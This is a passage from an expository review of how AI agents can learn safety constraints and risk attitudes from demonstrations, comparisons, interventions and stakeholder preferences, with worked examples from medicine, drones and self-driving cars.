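Applying the car's limit to the lorry is more complicated. If the lorry's agent plans ahead with an accurate model of its own brakes, it can calculate when to slow down to stay out of the car's 25-metre zone. But if a developer used the car's limit as an alarm, the alarm would go off too late for the lorry to stop.

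Qadri and colleagues tested the theory on two simulated vehicles, one more agile than the other, driving around a circular obstacle on about 200 routes. For each vehicle, the learned constraint resembled the computed set of states from which a collision was unavoidable, and was larger for the less agile one. The demonstrators were trained agents that knew where the obstacle was. Human demonstrators leave extra margins and make mistakes, so limits learned from them would probably be harder to interpret.

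The same problem could arise in medicine. Doctors at a rural clinic two hours from the nearest blood bank will avoid treatments that a city hospital can use safely because it can respond to bleeding within minutes. An agent that learned its limits at one site would need new ones at the other.

### Separating safety from other preferences

Comparisons can also reveal safety limits. In Safe RLHF, a method from 2024, people judge helpfulness and harm separately, and the developer fits a reward model to the helpfulness labels and a cost model to the harm labels. With only a single label, if someone preferred a cautious answer to a detailed one, the developer couldn't tell whether the detailed answer was dangerous or just too long. A 2025 version also requires the safety limit to hold with high confidence, since a cost model fitted to a finite number of labels may be wrong.

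Most existing comparisons mix the two. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, ask whether a developer can still extract a safety rule from them if the people who gave them had different goals but avoided the same dangers. They assume that each person's reward is the sum of a personal part and a shared penalty $K$ for anything unsafe. Everyone will prefer every safe trajectory to every unsafe one if

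$$K > 2 L\, r_{\max}$$

where $L$ is the number of steps and $r_{\max}$ is the largest personal reward, positive or negative, at any step. With 20 steps worth at most 1 point each, the best unsafe trajectory earns 20 points before the penalty and the worst safe one earns −20, so a penalty above 40 settles every comparison. A reward model fitted to enough of these answers will also rank safe trajectories above unsafe ones. Limits that some people would break for a large enough benefit, such as the speed limit on the way to a hospital, fall outside this result.

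The fitted reward also includes the crowd's personal goals, which cause problems when a developer adds that reward to the one for a new task. Lin and Brown therefore use the comparisons to learn a set of skills, each suited to a different group of people. A higher-level policy then performs the new task by choosing between these skills. Its reward has no safety term, but if all the skills are safe, the policy has no unsafe behaviour to choose.

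The table gives averages over six simulated environments with speed limits or forbidden areas. A reward of 1.00 equals that of a method that knows the true safety rule, and violations are relative to those of an agent trained on the task alone.

| Training | Task reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus a reward fitted to safety-only comparisons | 1.04 | 0.01 |
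| Task reward plus a reward fitted to mixed comparisons, equal weights | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Skills learned from mixed comparisons (two versions) | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |

Separate safety labels worked best, which supports collecting them when possible. With mixed labels, the weighted sum became unreliable when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others. With a weight of 0.1 on the learned reward, the agent broke the safety rule on many tasks. With a weight of 0.9, it was safe but did well only on tasks the dominant group liked. The skills were much less sensitive to this imbalance.

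All the comparisons came from formulas in which the safety rule really was shared. When Lin and Brown reversed some answers at random, violations increased but task reward hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only task performance would not have noticed the bad labels.

### Learning from people who stop the agent

Watching an agent and stopping it when something looks wrong is easier than comparing trajectories. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, turned such stops into a warning system with a guarantee. A person watches simulated flights of a small drone and ends any flight that becomes unsafe. Each stop adds one unsafe state to the data, described by nine numbers for the drone's position, orientation and velocity. The basic method then works as follows:

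1. For each of the $N$ unsafe states, find the distance to the nearest other one.
2. Sort these distances from smallest to largest.
3. Choose the share ε of unsafe flights that the system may miss. The threshold $r$ is the distance at position $(N+1)(1-\varepsilon)$ in the list, rounded up.
4. During a flight, give a warning whenever the drone's state is within $r$ of any recorded unsafe state.

With 25 stops and ε = 20%, the position is 26 × 0.8 = 20.8, so the threshold is the 21st smallest distance. The reasoning behind this is simple. If the next unsafe state comes from the same source as the other 25, its distance to its nearest neighbour is equally likely to have any rank among the 26. The chance that it ranks in the lowest 21 is 21/26, or about 81%. Statisticians call this approach conformal prediction. It gives

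$$P(\text{no warning} \mid \text{the person would have stopped the flight}) \le \varepsilon$$

with no assumption about what unsafe states look like. The bound is an average over possible sets of 25 stops, so one unlucky set can do worse. If 52% of flights become unsafe, at most 0.2 × 52%, or about 10%, of all flights will do so without a warning.

The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, so a system that warned constantly would satisfy it. To reduce false alarms, Feldman and colleagues subtract the distance to the nearest safe state, which preserves the guarantee. They tested this version on a simulated drone whose controller did not know about four obstacles in the room. A collision ended the flight automatically, so the test required no human judgement. Without warnings, 52% of flights crashed. With a warning system built from 25 crashes and ε = 20%, none of 50 test flights crashed, though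 the system had to warn often.

A warning alone doesn't get the drone to its destination. Forbidding the controller to enter the suspect region reduced crashes only to 32% (with ε now at 10%). The drone took new routes and hit the corners of obstacles, where the region had gaps. A backup mode reduced crashes to 14%. In this mode, the drone follows its original controller until its planned path enters the region, then steers towards an earlier flight that ended safely.

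The guarantee covers missed warnings but not what the drone does after a warning. If every warning had led to a safe recovery, at most 5.2% of flights would have crashed, compared with the 14% that crashed in this test. Over 20 repetitions with new data, the crash rate was close to the prediction, but Feldman and colleagues describe this as a heuristic.

One of the researchers then watched 100 simulated flights through a model of a real room and stopped 52 that they judged unsafe, for example because the drone flew too close to a table or through a ladder. The researchers set ε to 9.6%, aiming for 5% unsafe flights, and flew the real drone 30 times between six pairs of start and end points. It flew higher over the table and didn't fly through the ladder. The warning score occasionally crossed the threshold, perhaps because the real drone didn't move exactly as simulated.

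The system learns one person's idea of danger, so it also misses any hazards that person overlooks. If two people disagree, the researchers suggest keeping a separate region for each person and warning when the drone enters either. The system also needs examples of every kind of failure. When the training flights started from only one side of the room, the miss rate rose well above the 5% target as more test flights started from the other side. When a quarter of the training flights started from that other side, the miss rate stayed near 5%.

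Examples are hard to collect when failures are rare. If a policy fails once in 10,000 runs, someone would have to watch about 250,000 runs to see 25 failures. Even then, ε could not go below 1/26, or about 4%.

### Ethical limits

People may disagree about whether an agent was respectful, even if they would all agree that something went wrong when a drone hit a ladder. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, studied this with 21 people who watched an agent in a simple farming game. In the game, four agents each own an orchard, and one of them can pick apples, collect rubbish and wander onto its neighbours' land. Each participant discussed examples with a chatbot and then labelled the same 50 scenarios as respectful or not.

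The participants used 12 different criteria, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard or took other agents' apples, and only one pair of participants used the same set. Fleiss' kappa was 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Models trained on 30 labels from a single person predicted that person's other labels with 59% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A single model trained on all 630 labels scored 48%, and the additional data did not help because the labels contradicted each other.

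In a second study, nine people decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve, given who would die in each case. Agreement was higher, with a kappa of 0.46, and pooling their answers made little difference, since the shared model scored 77% and the individual models 79%. Whether one ethical rule can serve everyone therefore depends on the question, and a developer can check by having people label the same cases before pooling their answers.

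People's judgements also changed during the task. Many participants began with a simple idea of respect, usually staying on one's own land, and revised it after seeing examples that didn't fit. In the driving study, one participant added new factors when the original ones failed to separate two groups of victims, while another kept the same rules throughout. An early label may therefore reflect a view the person has since given up.

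Blair and colleagues did not measure how often people would give the same answer on another day, so we don't know how much inconsistency limits any model's accuracy. Suppose a person choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney gives their considered answer 85% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. A perfect model of their considered view would still disagree with 15% of their labels. A developer can estimate this inconsistency by repeating some questions in a later session. A question whose answers keep changing is a poor basis for a rule that the agent must never break.

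### Putting the limit into words

People can explain their rule instead of labelling hundreds of cases. Blair and colleagues' chatbot asked participants to explain their judgement of a few examples, guessed which features mattered to them, and suggested others to consider. A language model then used the conversation to judge new cases. For judgements about respect, it reached 68% accuracy after each participant had explained about four examples, better than the individual models trained on 30 labels. For the driving dilemmas, it reached 65%, well below the 79% of models trained on labels and a numerical description of each case.

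The suggestions and reflection seemed to help, since accuracy fell to 59% for respect and 53% for driving without them. But this comparison favours the full conversation, because participants labelled the test cases after talking to the chatbot, while the weaker version used only what they had said before the chatbot made suggestions. Some participants changed their definition of respect because of those suggestions, so the chatbot may have partly created the views it then predicted well.

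A written rule has two advantages that accuracy doesn't measure. It can cover a catastrophe that appears in none of the examples, and the people it affects can read it and object before anyone trains an agent on it. Developers of language models already train models on written principles, as Anthropic does with its constitution for Claude. However, training a model towards a principle doesn't make the principle a mathematical constraint, because the model can still misread it or fail to follow it. A word such as "respect" also doesn't specify which of the 12 criteria count, so someone has to decide.

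A hospital can reduce this problem by writing its firmest rules in terms a program can check, such as a maximum dose, and blocking any action that breaks them. Principles that need interpretation can then guide the choice among the remaining actions.

### Fixed and adjustable safety in cars

In personalised driving, it matters which parts of the objective a user can change. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, 2025) describes a driving agent that lets the passenger set weights for speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness during the drive. A separate core reward, which the passenger cannot change, penalises collisions, leaving the road, crossing into other lanes and speeding.

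The weights had clear effects in a simulator. On a right turn, the car's sideways acceleration peaked at 4.2 metres per second squared in the aggressive style and 0.9 in the comfortable one, and it stayed in its lane in both. But the fixed core is still a reward, so it doesn't guarantee a fixed level of safety. The aggressive style rewards hard acceleration and sharp turns, which may compete with the penalty for a collision. The published collision rates are averages over 540 combinations of weights, so they don't show whether aggressive settings cause more crashes. The system is also far from ready for roads, since it completed only 57% of its route on average and ignored traffic lights.

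*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets a passenger's instructions change how a driving system defines safety. The system learns a long-term style from 30 people's driving in a simulator and also responds to remarks such as "I'm late for work". During training, a language model such as GPT-5 takes an instruction and a description of the scene, and generates proposed weights for safety, efficiency and comfort. It also generates a proposed safety threshold for time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit something if nothing changed speed or direction.

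Suppose the car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is two seconds. With a threshold of three seconds, the car earns no safety reward. If an instruction lowered the threshold to 1.5 seconds, the same situation would earn the full reward. The car's safety score could then stay perfect while the real margin shrank, so a fair safety comparison between driving styles would need to use the same threshold for all of them.

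Wang and colleagues report that the system adapts to instructions while maintaining safety, and that people could recognise individual drivers' styles in its behaviour. Adjusting the threshold is reasonable up to a point, since a nervous passenger may want a wider margin than the law requires. A developer could let instructions raise the threshold but never lower it below a fixed minimum. The developer can't work out that minimum from the passenger's remark about being late, and nobody has asked the driver in front or a pedestrian crossing the road where it should be.

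## Whose preferences and whose risk tolerance count

A high-stakes agent's decisions usually affect several people, and those who control how cautious it is are often not those who get hurt. A pedestrian, for example, has an interest in how hard an automated car brakes but cannot adjust it.

| Person | What they stand to lose | Control over the agent's caution |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Life or health | Often only consent or refusal |
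| Clinician | Reputation, time | Can override a recommendation |
| Hospital | Money, lawsuits | Sets limits and defaults |
| Insurer | Money | Decides which treatments to pay for |
| Passenger | Life, health, time | May choose a driving style |
| Pedestrian | Life or health | None |
| Manufacturer | Sales, lawsuits | Sets limits and defaults |
| Regulator | Public trust | Can require changes or forbid use |

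If an insurer covers only a cheap drug with a 3% risk of infection, rather than a more expensive one with a 1% risk, the insurer saves money and two more patients in every hundred get an infection.

In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian at night. According to Clatterbuck and colleagues, Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that would probably have prevented the crash, and its replacement delayed hard braking by one second to avoid false alarms. The car alerted its test driver 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had chosen a risk that the pedestrian bore, but prosecutors charged only the test driver. Investigators said the probable cause was that a phone had distracted her, but they also criticised Uber's safety culture.

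### The agent as proxy and the agent as tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models of how an agent should relate to its user. A *proxy* represents the user, as an executor represents an estate, and copies the user's risk attitude. An *off-the-shelf tool* is a means to good results, and the developer sets or limits its risk attitude. Many designs fall between these two models. A developer can copy the user's attitude within limits, start from a default that adjusts to the user, or offer a menu of fixed attitudes, as pension schemes do with portfolios.

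The case for a proxy, an agent that adopts its user's attitude to risk, is strongest when the agent represents the user or when the user cares about the risk itself as well as the result. Users may also trust an agent more if it acts as they would, and find it easier to accept responsibility for what it does. Replacing a competent adult's attitude with the developer's can be paternalistic. But a proxy depends on an accurate measurement of the user's attitude, and people's answers about lotteries are unreliable.

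A developer can test a tool that has a fixed attitude to risk on many cases and publish the results. For example, the developer of an AI travel agent could report how often users of each version miss a flight and how long they wait at airports. This is harder for an agent fitted to one person. A tool with a fixed attitude can also avoid copying a user's recklessness.

Developers owe their users a duty of care. They are negligent if they never test how an agent behaves under different risk settings, and reckless if they know the agent takes unreasonable risks and release it anyway. Users who choose from a menu of options with clear track records take on some responsibility for the risk, but Clatterbuck and colleagues think a developer may still have reason to leave out the most extreme options.

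A passenger in a self-driving car cannot consent to risk on a pedestrian's behalf. Even a cautious user can endanger others, because an agent driving someone who dreads being late may speed. If many agents take more risk than people do, cautious people may also have to take more, just as slow drivers speed up in fast traffic. Developers therefore have a duty to limit an agent's risk-taking even when its user is content with it. If a harm must never happen, the limit should be a hard constraint.

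### One choice or a thousand

The right attitude to risk may also depend on how many decisions are considered together. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, imagines a rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would save the one, and Thoma finds this neither irrational nor immoral. An agent that stands in for a single dispatcher could make the same choice.

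A designer or regulator controls many such choices at once. Over 100 independent emergencies, the cautious rule saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average and is almost certain to save more than the cautious rule, as with the hundred bets that Rabin describes. Thoma concludes that, from the designer's or regulator's perspective, the agent should be risk-neutral in each choice.

The same applies to a car that has a 0.3% chance of killing one person if it stays in its lane and a 0.1% chance of killing two if it changes lanes. A driver might stay in the lane to rule out killing two people. Over a million such encounters, staying would kill about 3,000 people and changing lanes about 2,000.

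This argument is persuasive for a regulator counting lives, but it requires the risks to be largely independent. If every car runs the same software and misjudges distances in fog, the errors occur together and don't cancel out across many cars. A good average also doesn't remove the risk to each person. A hospital that gives 1,000 patients the higher dose from the earlier example can be almost sure of a better average result, but each patient still faces a 15% chance of death.

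Letting everyone choose their own setting respects reasonable disagreement, but it can leave everyone worse off. Thoma cites the worry that each car owner might pick a selfish setting even though they would all prefer that everybody picked a considerate one. In that case, a shared rule is better from each owner's point of view.

### Choosing for someone whose attitude is unknown

An unconscious patient cannot answer a threshold question. When a person's attitude to risk is unknown, Buchak proposes assuming the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss her example of a driver whose back seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but can be late because of the repair without asking them.

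The dosing example gives this some support. A patient who goes by the average loses only 5 points if the agent is too cautious. The cautious patient, with a CVaR at α = 0.25, values the higher dose at 40 points and the standard dose at 80, and so loses 40 if the agent is too bold. (Comparing the two losses assumes that a point means the same to both patients.)

Patients can lose more from caution when the treatment is safer. Suppose the higher dose has only a 1% chance of death and so averages 99 points. If the most cautious reasonable patient would accept at most a 0.4% chance, Buchak's rule withholds the dose from everyone whose attitude is unknown. Patients who go by the average then lose 19 points each. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on which attitudes count as "within reason".

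Clatterbuck and colleagues object that a person can also complain about missing a chance at something good. A developer who treats that complaint as less serious than a complaint about a loss is already being risk-averse, so the argument for a cautious default assumes part of what it is meant to prove.

The agent could also use the typical risk tolerance of people of the same age, sex or background as the patient. Suppose patients under 60 accept a risk of up to 6% on average and older patients up to 4%, with a standard deviation of three percentage points within each group. If the groups are equally large, age group accounts for a tenth of the variation in these limits. If the limits are normally distributed, about a quarter of the older patients would accept more risk than the average younger one. Such a default may be better than a guess, but the agent should drop it as soon as the patient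 can answer.

Developers of language models set a default attitude to risk even if they never discuss it. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, offered nine models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50–50 gamble worth ten tokens on average. The tokens went to the model itself, another AI or a human whose preferences the model had to estimate. Kimi K3 treated the gamble as equal to 9.6 sure tokens for itself but 7.8 for a human, and Claude Opus 5 treated it as equal to 9.1 and 8.0. Three other models were also more cautious for a human than for themselves, while four, including GPT-5.6, made no clear distinction. A user who says nothing about risk may therefore get more or less cautious choices depending on the model.

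### Latent Utility Q-Learning

People who can answer questions may still not know exactly how much each outcome matters to them. In *Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues (2023) treat each patient's priorities as hidden weights that add up to 1, and the patient's answers as noisy evidence of those weights. They designed the method with BEST in mind, a trial that randomly assigns patients with chronic low back pain to treatments in two stages. The trial's main measure covers pain, enjoyment of life and general activity, and patients differ in how much each of these matters to them.

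The method works as follows:

1. Ask about priorities. In BEST, patients make 12 choices between pairs of described scenarios and rank three outcomes. After treatment they also rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7.
2. Estimate the weights. A statistical model states how likely each answer is for given weights. A patient who puts a high weight on activity will usually, but not always, choose the scenario with more activity. Working backwards from the answers shows which weights are plausible.
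3. Predict each outcome under each treatment from the patient's history.
4. For the last decision, choose the treatment $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_j \bar{w}_j \, \hat{y}_j(a)$$

where $\bar{w}_j$ is the average plausible weight on outcome $j$ and $\hat{y}_j(a)$ is the predicted outcome.

5. Move back to the decision before. Choose the treatment that leads to the highest expected value, assuming the best choice later on.

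Estimating weights and outcomes separately makes the problem much easier, but it relies on the assumption that the hidden weights have no further influence on treatment or outcomes once the records include the patient's answers. This assumption fails if patients who care most about activity also do exercises that nobody records.

Using the average weights is only one way to handle uncertainty about them. In a hypothetical example, a patient's weight on physical function has a 60% chance of being 0.4 and a 40% chance of being 0.9. The remaining weight is on pain relief.

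| Treatment | Pain relief | Function | Value if weight is 0.4 | Value if weight is 0.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 7 | 5 | **6.2** | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Exercise | 4 | 9 | 6.0 | **8.5** | **7.0** |
| Both, at low intensity | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

The standard method picks exercise because it has the highest average. A *modal* version picks the drug, which is best under the likelier weight. A *robust* version picks the combination, which does best when each treatment is judged under its worst plausible weight. Zitovsky and colleagues suggest the robust version when a mistake about the patient's priorities could have serious consequences.

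Any caution in the three versions applies only to uncertainty about what the patient wants. All three still average over the treatment's possible outcomes, so a patient who dreads a bad result would have to express that some other way.

The published results come from simulations modelled on BEST, not from its patients. The table shows the average improvement over the trial's random assignment, on outcomes scored from 0 to 10, across 400 simulated trials of each size.

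| Method | 300 patients | 1,200 patients | 4,800 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights known | 0.169 | 0.202 | 0.303 |
| Latent Utility Q-Learning | 0.155 | 0.189 | 0.288 |
| Equal weights for everyone | 0.148 | 0.180 | 0.277 |
| Final satisfaction rating only | 0.076 | 0.153 | 0.341 |

The new method scored only about a hundredth of a point higher than equal weights. Even using the true weights added only two or three hundredths, so preferences made little difference to the best attainable score with these simulated treatments. With 4,800 patients, optimising the satisfaction rating overtook every other method, including the one given the true weights. Errors in predicting outcomes must therefore have lowered that method's score by more than the true weights raised it.

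In a separate simulation with eight decisions and 600 patients, the new method's advantage over equal weights grew to about 0.05 points. The satisfaction method produced less than half the improvement of the others. Questionnaires therefore seem more useful over a long course of treatment, but only a trial with real patients could show whether they improve care.

### A single weight between patients and doctors

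Latent Utility Q-Learning serves one patient at a time, but patients and clinicians often disagree. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, cite a survey about six features of cholesterol-lowering drugs. Patients ranked how they take the drug and how often just behind the risk of liver damage, while providers ranked both last, a disagreement that averaging the answers would hide.

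PiPrO makes the balance explicit with a single number, α. (This has nothing to do with the α in CVaR.) At 1 only the community's side counts, and at 0 only the physicians' side does. The program receives two numerical summaries of each case, one written from each side's viewpoint. The same small neural network scores both, and the prediction comes from

$$\alpha\, s_{\text{community}} + (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{physician}}$$

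During training, the program tries different values of α and favours those that earn more agreement from the two sides.

Templin and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated cases with a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient takes a medicine as prescribed. The simulated community judged every case, but a fixed share of its answers were flipped at random. The simulated physicians judged only some cases and were biased towards predicting that patients would take the medicine. α moved towards the physicians as the community's answers became noisier, and towards the community as the physicians became more biased. It stayed near 0.5 when both sources were poor.

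These shifts often went too far. Predictions were most accurate with α between about 0.4 and 0.6 in all four conditions where the researchers checked, but the learned α tended towards 0 or 1 when only one source was poor. A simplified calculation suggests why. If predictions agree with the community 90% of the time and with physicians 80%, the weighted agreement is 0.8 + 0.1α, which is highest at α = 1, so a small difference in agreement can give one group all the weight.

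Both kinds of feedback in the simulation were also distorted copies of one correct answer, so every disagreement meant that someone was mistaken. Real patients who mind a daily injection are not mistaken about adherence. If their judgements differ from the recorded outcome because they value something else, a similar program could treat their values as noise and give their feedback less weight. The simulation shows that α can respond to unreliable feedback, but not how much weight patients' feedback should have.

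### How pooled comparisons hide a minority

Most preference learning has no equivalent of α. Developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward function, which sets the balance between groups without anyone choosing it.

In an invented example, a hospital wants a standard treatment for a throat condition. Treatment A works fastest but can permanently damage the voice. Three groups of patients rate the options from 0 to 100, taking the risks into account, and always choose the one they rate higher.

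| | Share of patients | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Want speed, then few visits | 45% | 80 | 75 | 60 |
| Want speed, then few side effects | 35% | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Depend on their voice for work | 20% | 0 | 70 | 65 |
| **Average rating** | | **64** | **72** | **66** |
| **Comparisons won** | | **80%** | **42.5%** | **27.5%** |
| **Fitted Bradley-Terry score** | | **1.63** | **0.46** | **0** |

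Treatment A has the lowest average rating but the highest fitted score, because each answer counts as one vote regardless of how strong the preference is. The first two groups prefer A to B by only 5 or 10 points, while the third prefers B by 70. If the third group rated A at 60 instead of 0, A would have the highest average rating, 76, but every comparison would come out the same. No algorithm can therefore distinguish the two cases using only the comparisons.

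Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for information that influences people's answers but never reaches the reward model. Here it is the group a patient belongs to, but it can also be the criterion someone had in mind or a mistake they tend to make. The researchers prove that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a sufficiently flexible reward model, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule based on the average share of comparisons an option wins. They also prove that comparisons with hidden context cannot always recover the ranking by average utility.

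The fitted ranking matches average utility when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. A harm that only some people dread violates that condition. An example from the research is a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly high-income users prefer not to read about grants for poorer students. Pooled feedback trains the chatbot to leave out information that poorer students badly need.

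### Separate models, distributions and voting rules

If developers know which group gave each answer, they can fit a separate model to each group's answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had judged how helpful a chatbot's responses were and others how harmless. They used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful responses, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one. The rate was 25% for a model fitted to all the data, 52% for one fitted only to the helpfulness judgements and 4% for one fitted only to the harmlessness judgements. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful response to ordinary prompts, so a developer would still have to combine the two models.

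The hospital would also have to know in advance that it matters how much a person depends on their voice. Templin and colleagues describe a related method that tells a single model which online community it is serving. They repeat a warning that this may reinforce the community's biases.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that doesn't need group labels. It gives each option a range of possible scores instead of a single score, and a wide range is a sign that people disagree. A measure of how much variation the visible features explain was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data, and 0.53 for the two combined. Judging each response by the bottom 1% of its range cut one version's jailbreak rate from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

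For the throat patients, such a model could show that people disagree about A, which would give the hospital a reason to ask why. Choosing by the low end of the range would probably rule A out whether the third group rated it at 0 or at 60, because the comparisons are the same either way. The rule therefore gives people who mildly dislike an outcome much the same protection as people who dread it.

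Other researchers start from the properties that a fair voting rule should have. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats reward fitting as a rule that combines people's comparisons into one ranking. One requirement, Pareto optimality, is that the reward must rank B above C if everyone prefers B to C. Another, pairwise majority consistency, is that the reward must follow the majority on every pair whenever those majorities form a consistent ranking.

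Standard methods can violate both properties when the reward is a weighted sum of features. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a 2024 theorem shows that the Bradley-Terry fit can rank an option below one that every voter considers worse. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) looks for the smallest adjustments to individual options' scores that would prevent this. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that weighting some comparisons more heavily during fitting can also restore both properties.

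Neither property would help the patients who depend on their voice. None of the three pairs has unanimous agreement, and majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, which is the ranking the pooled reward already gives.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a rule that assigns probabilities to options, taking into account each group's share of the population. In its simplest form, such a rule would give A to 80% of patients and B to 20%. This is a reasonable way to vary a chatbot's answers, but a hospital that assigned treatments by lot would still give A to 80% of the patients who depend on their voice.

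The hospital doesn't need a standard treatment for patients who can say what they want. Giving each group its first choice would raise the average rating to 78, from 72 if everyone got B. Preferences have to be pooled only when people must share one rule, such as a default for unconscious patients or the distance at which every car brakes for a pedestrian. In those cases the developer can ask each group for the largest chance of the harm it would accept. If most patients would accept a 5% chance of losing their voice but a fifth of patients would accept only 0.1%, the hospital can see how strongly the minority objects and has to decide openly whether to overrule it.

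## How feedback can misrepresent what stakeholders want

Even if a hospital asks every group of patients about risk, the answers it records can misrepresent what those patients want. Someone watches what the agent did, forms an opinion and answers a question about it. An algorithm then infers the person's preferences from the answer, and the agent is trained on the result. Errors can enter at each of these steps, and training can make them larger.

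### Judging results or judging decisions

The standard preference model assumes that people choose between clips of behaviour by comparing *partial returns*, the sums of the rewards within each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) shows a flaw in this model with an example. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In another, a car that was about to crash swerves and only scrapes the wall. Only the second clip includes any damage, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first, even though that car is about to crash.

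Knox and colleagues propose that people judge *regret* instead, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

$$V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{rewards in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from that point on. Suppose a crash costs 100 points and a scrape costs 5. The first car starts out safe, with a $V^*$ of 0, and ends with a $V^*$ of −100, so its regret is 100. The second car could not have avoided the scrape. Its $V^*$ was −5 at the start and 0 at the end, so its regret is zero. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, partial return gives the first clip a 99% chance of being chosen, while regret gives it almost none.

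When outcomes depend on chance, regret compares the average result of the chosen action with that of the best action, so luck doesn't affect it. Buying a winning lottery ticket has a high partial return even though it was a poor decision.

To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a game in which a van crosses a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earns 50 dollars, hitting a sheep costs 50, and each move costs a dollar or two. After excluding people who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction penalty was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return, and 0.69 for guessing. Regret therefore fits better, but neither model fits well. A penalty of 0.57 corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, and 0.62 to about 54%.

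The better fit mattered most when data was scarce. With small sets of preferences, the regret model produced a near-optimal van more often than the partial-return model, while with large sets both models produced one. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons to help the partial-return model. Without them, it produced a van that did worse than one moving at random.

Judgements of decisions can also contain information about risk that judgements of results lack. In one of Knox and colleagues' proofs, an agent can either take 0 points for certain or accept a gamble with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. Someone who always picks the better result will rank winning above the sure option and the sure option above losing, whether the prize is 9 points or 11. But the gamble gains points on average only if the prize is above 10. Someone who judges decisions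 will approve of the gamble when the prize is 11 and disapprove when it is 9, even if they see the agent win.

This does not solve the problem of learning a risk attitude, because Knox and colleagues define the best decision as the one with the highest average reward. If a cautious patient disapproves of the gamble at 11 points, the algorithm will estimate that the patient values the prize at less than 10.

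### Changing people's answers to fit the model

A developer can also try to influence people to give feedback that fits the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the same delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025).

| What the researchers did | People per group | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed each path's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Clear shift towards whichever they displayed |
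| Taught people to calculate one of them | 10 | Clear shift towards whichever they taught |
| Taught this in one game, then asked about another | 10 | Clear shift towards partial return, none towards regret |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Small shift towards partial return, no significant shift towards regret |

In practice, developers can't display the true figures because they are still trying to learn the reward. Training people is possible but tiring, and those who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating when they moved to a new game. Rewording the question takes almost no effort. The neutral wording was "Which path do you prefer?" and the alternatives were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

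Making people's answers agree more closely with a preference model does not guarantee a better agent. People taught to judge paths by partial return did so, but vans trained on the rewards fitted to their answers performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to limits on what partial return can reveal about the reward. For example, adding two points to every move changes no comparison between paths of equal length. But if a move that lost one point now earns one, the van scores highest by never reaching its destination.

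Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then added chance to the game, with tunnels that sent the van to a random other tunnel. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would judge both what the van earned and where it ended up, including any luck. The answers moved significantly towards regret, which ignores luck, but not towards the intended model. The question about decision-making, which was meant to produce regret judgements, had no significant effect. With ten people per group and several comparisons, the unintended shift might be a fluke, but a developer cannot assume that a new wording will have its intended effect.

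It is unclear whether answers changed in this way still express the person's own preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they alter only how people express a preference, not the underlying reward. Their experiments cannot test this claim, because the researchers gave participants the reward in dollars and asked them to apply it. Patients are not given a reward in advance, and may work out what they want while answering.

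In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked fifty people to compare pairs of AI responses and explain their choices. On four trials each, the page that asked for the explanation showed the rejected response as the one they had picked. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of these trials. One had chosen a sound explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the other, inaccurate response as specific and accurate. People would probably notice more often if the swapped choice were between surgery and tablets, because they would care more about it. But a procedure for collecting preferences can also change them. Wu cites earlier experiments in which secretly reversing people's stated political attitudes shifted how they intended to vote.

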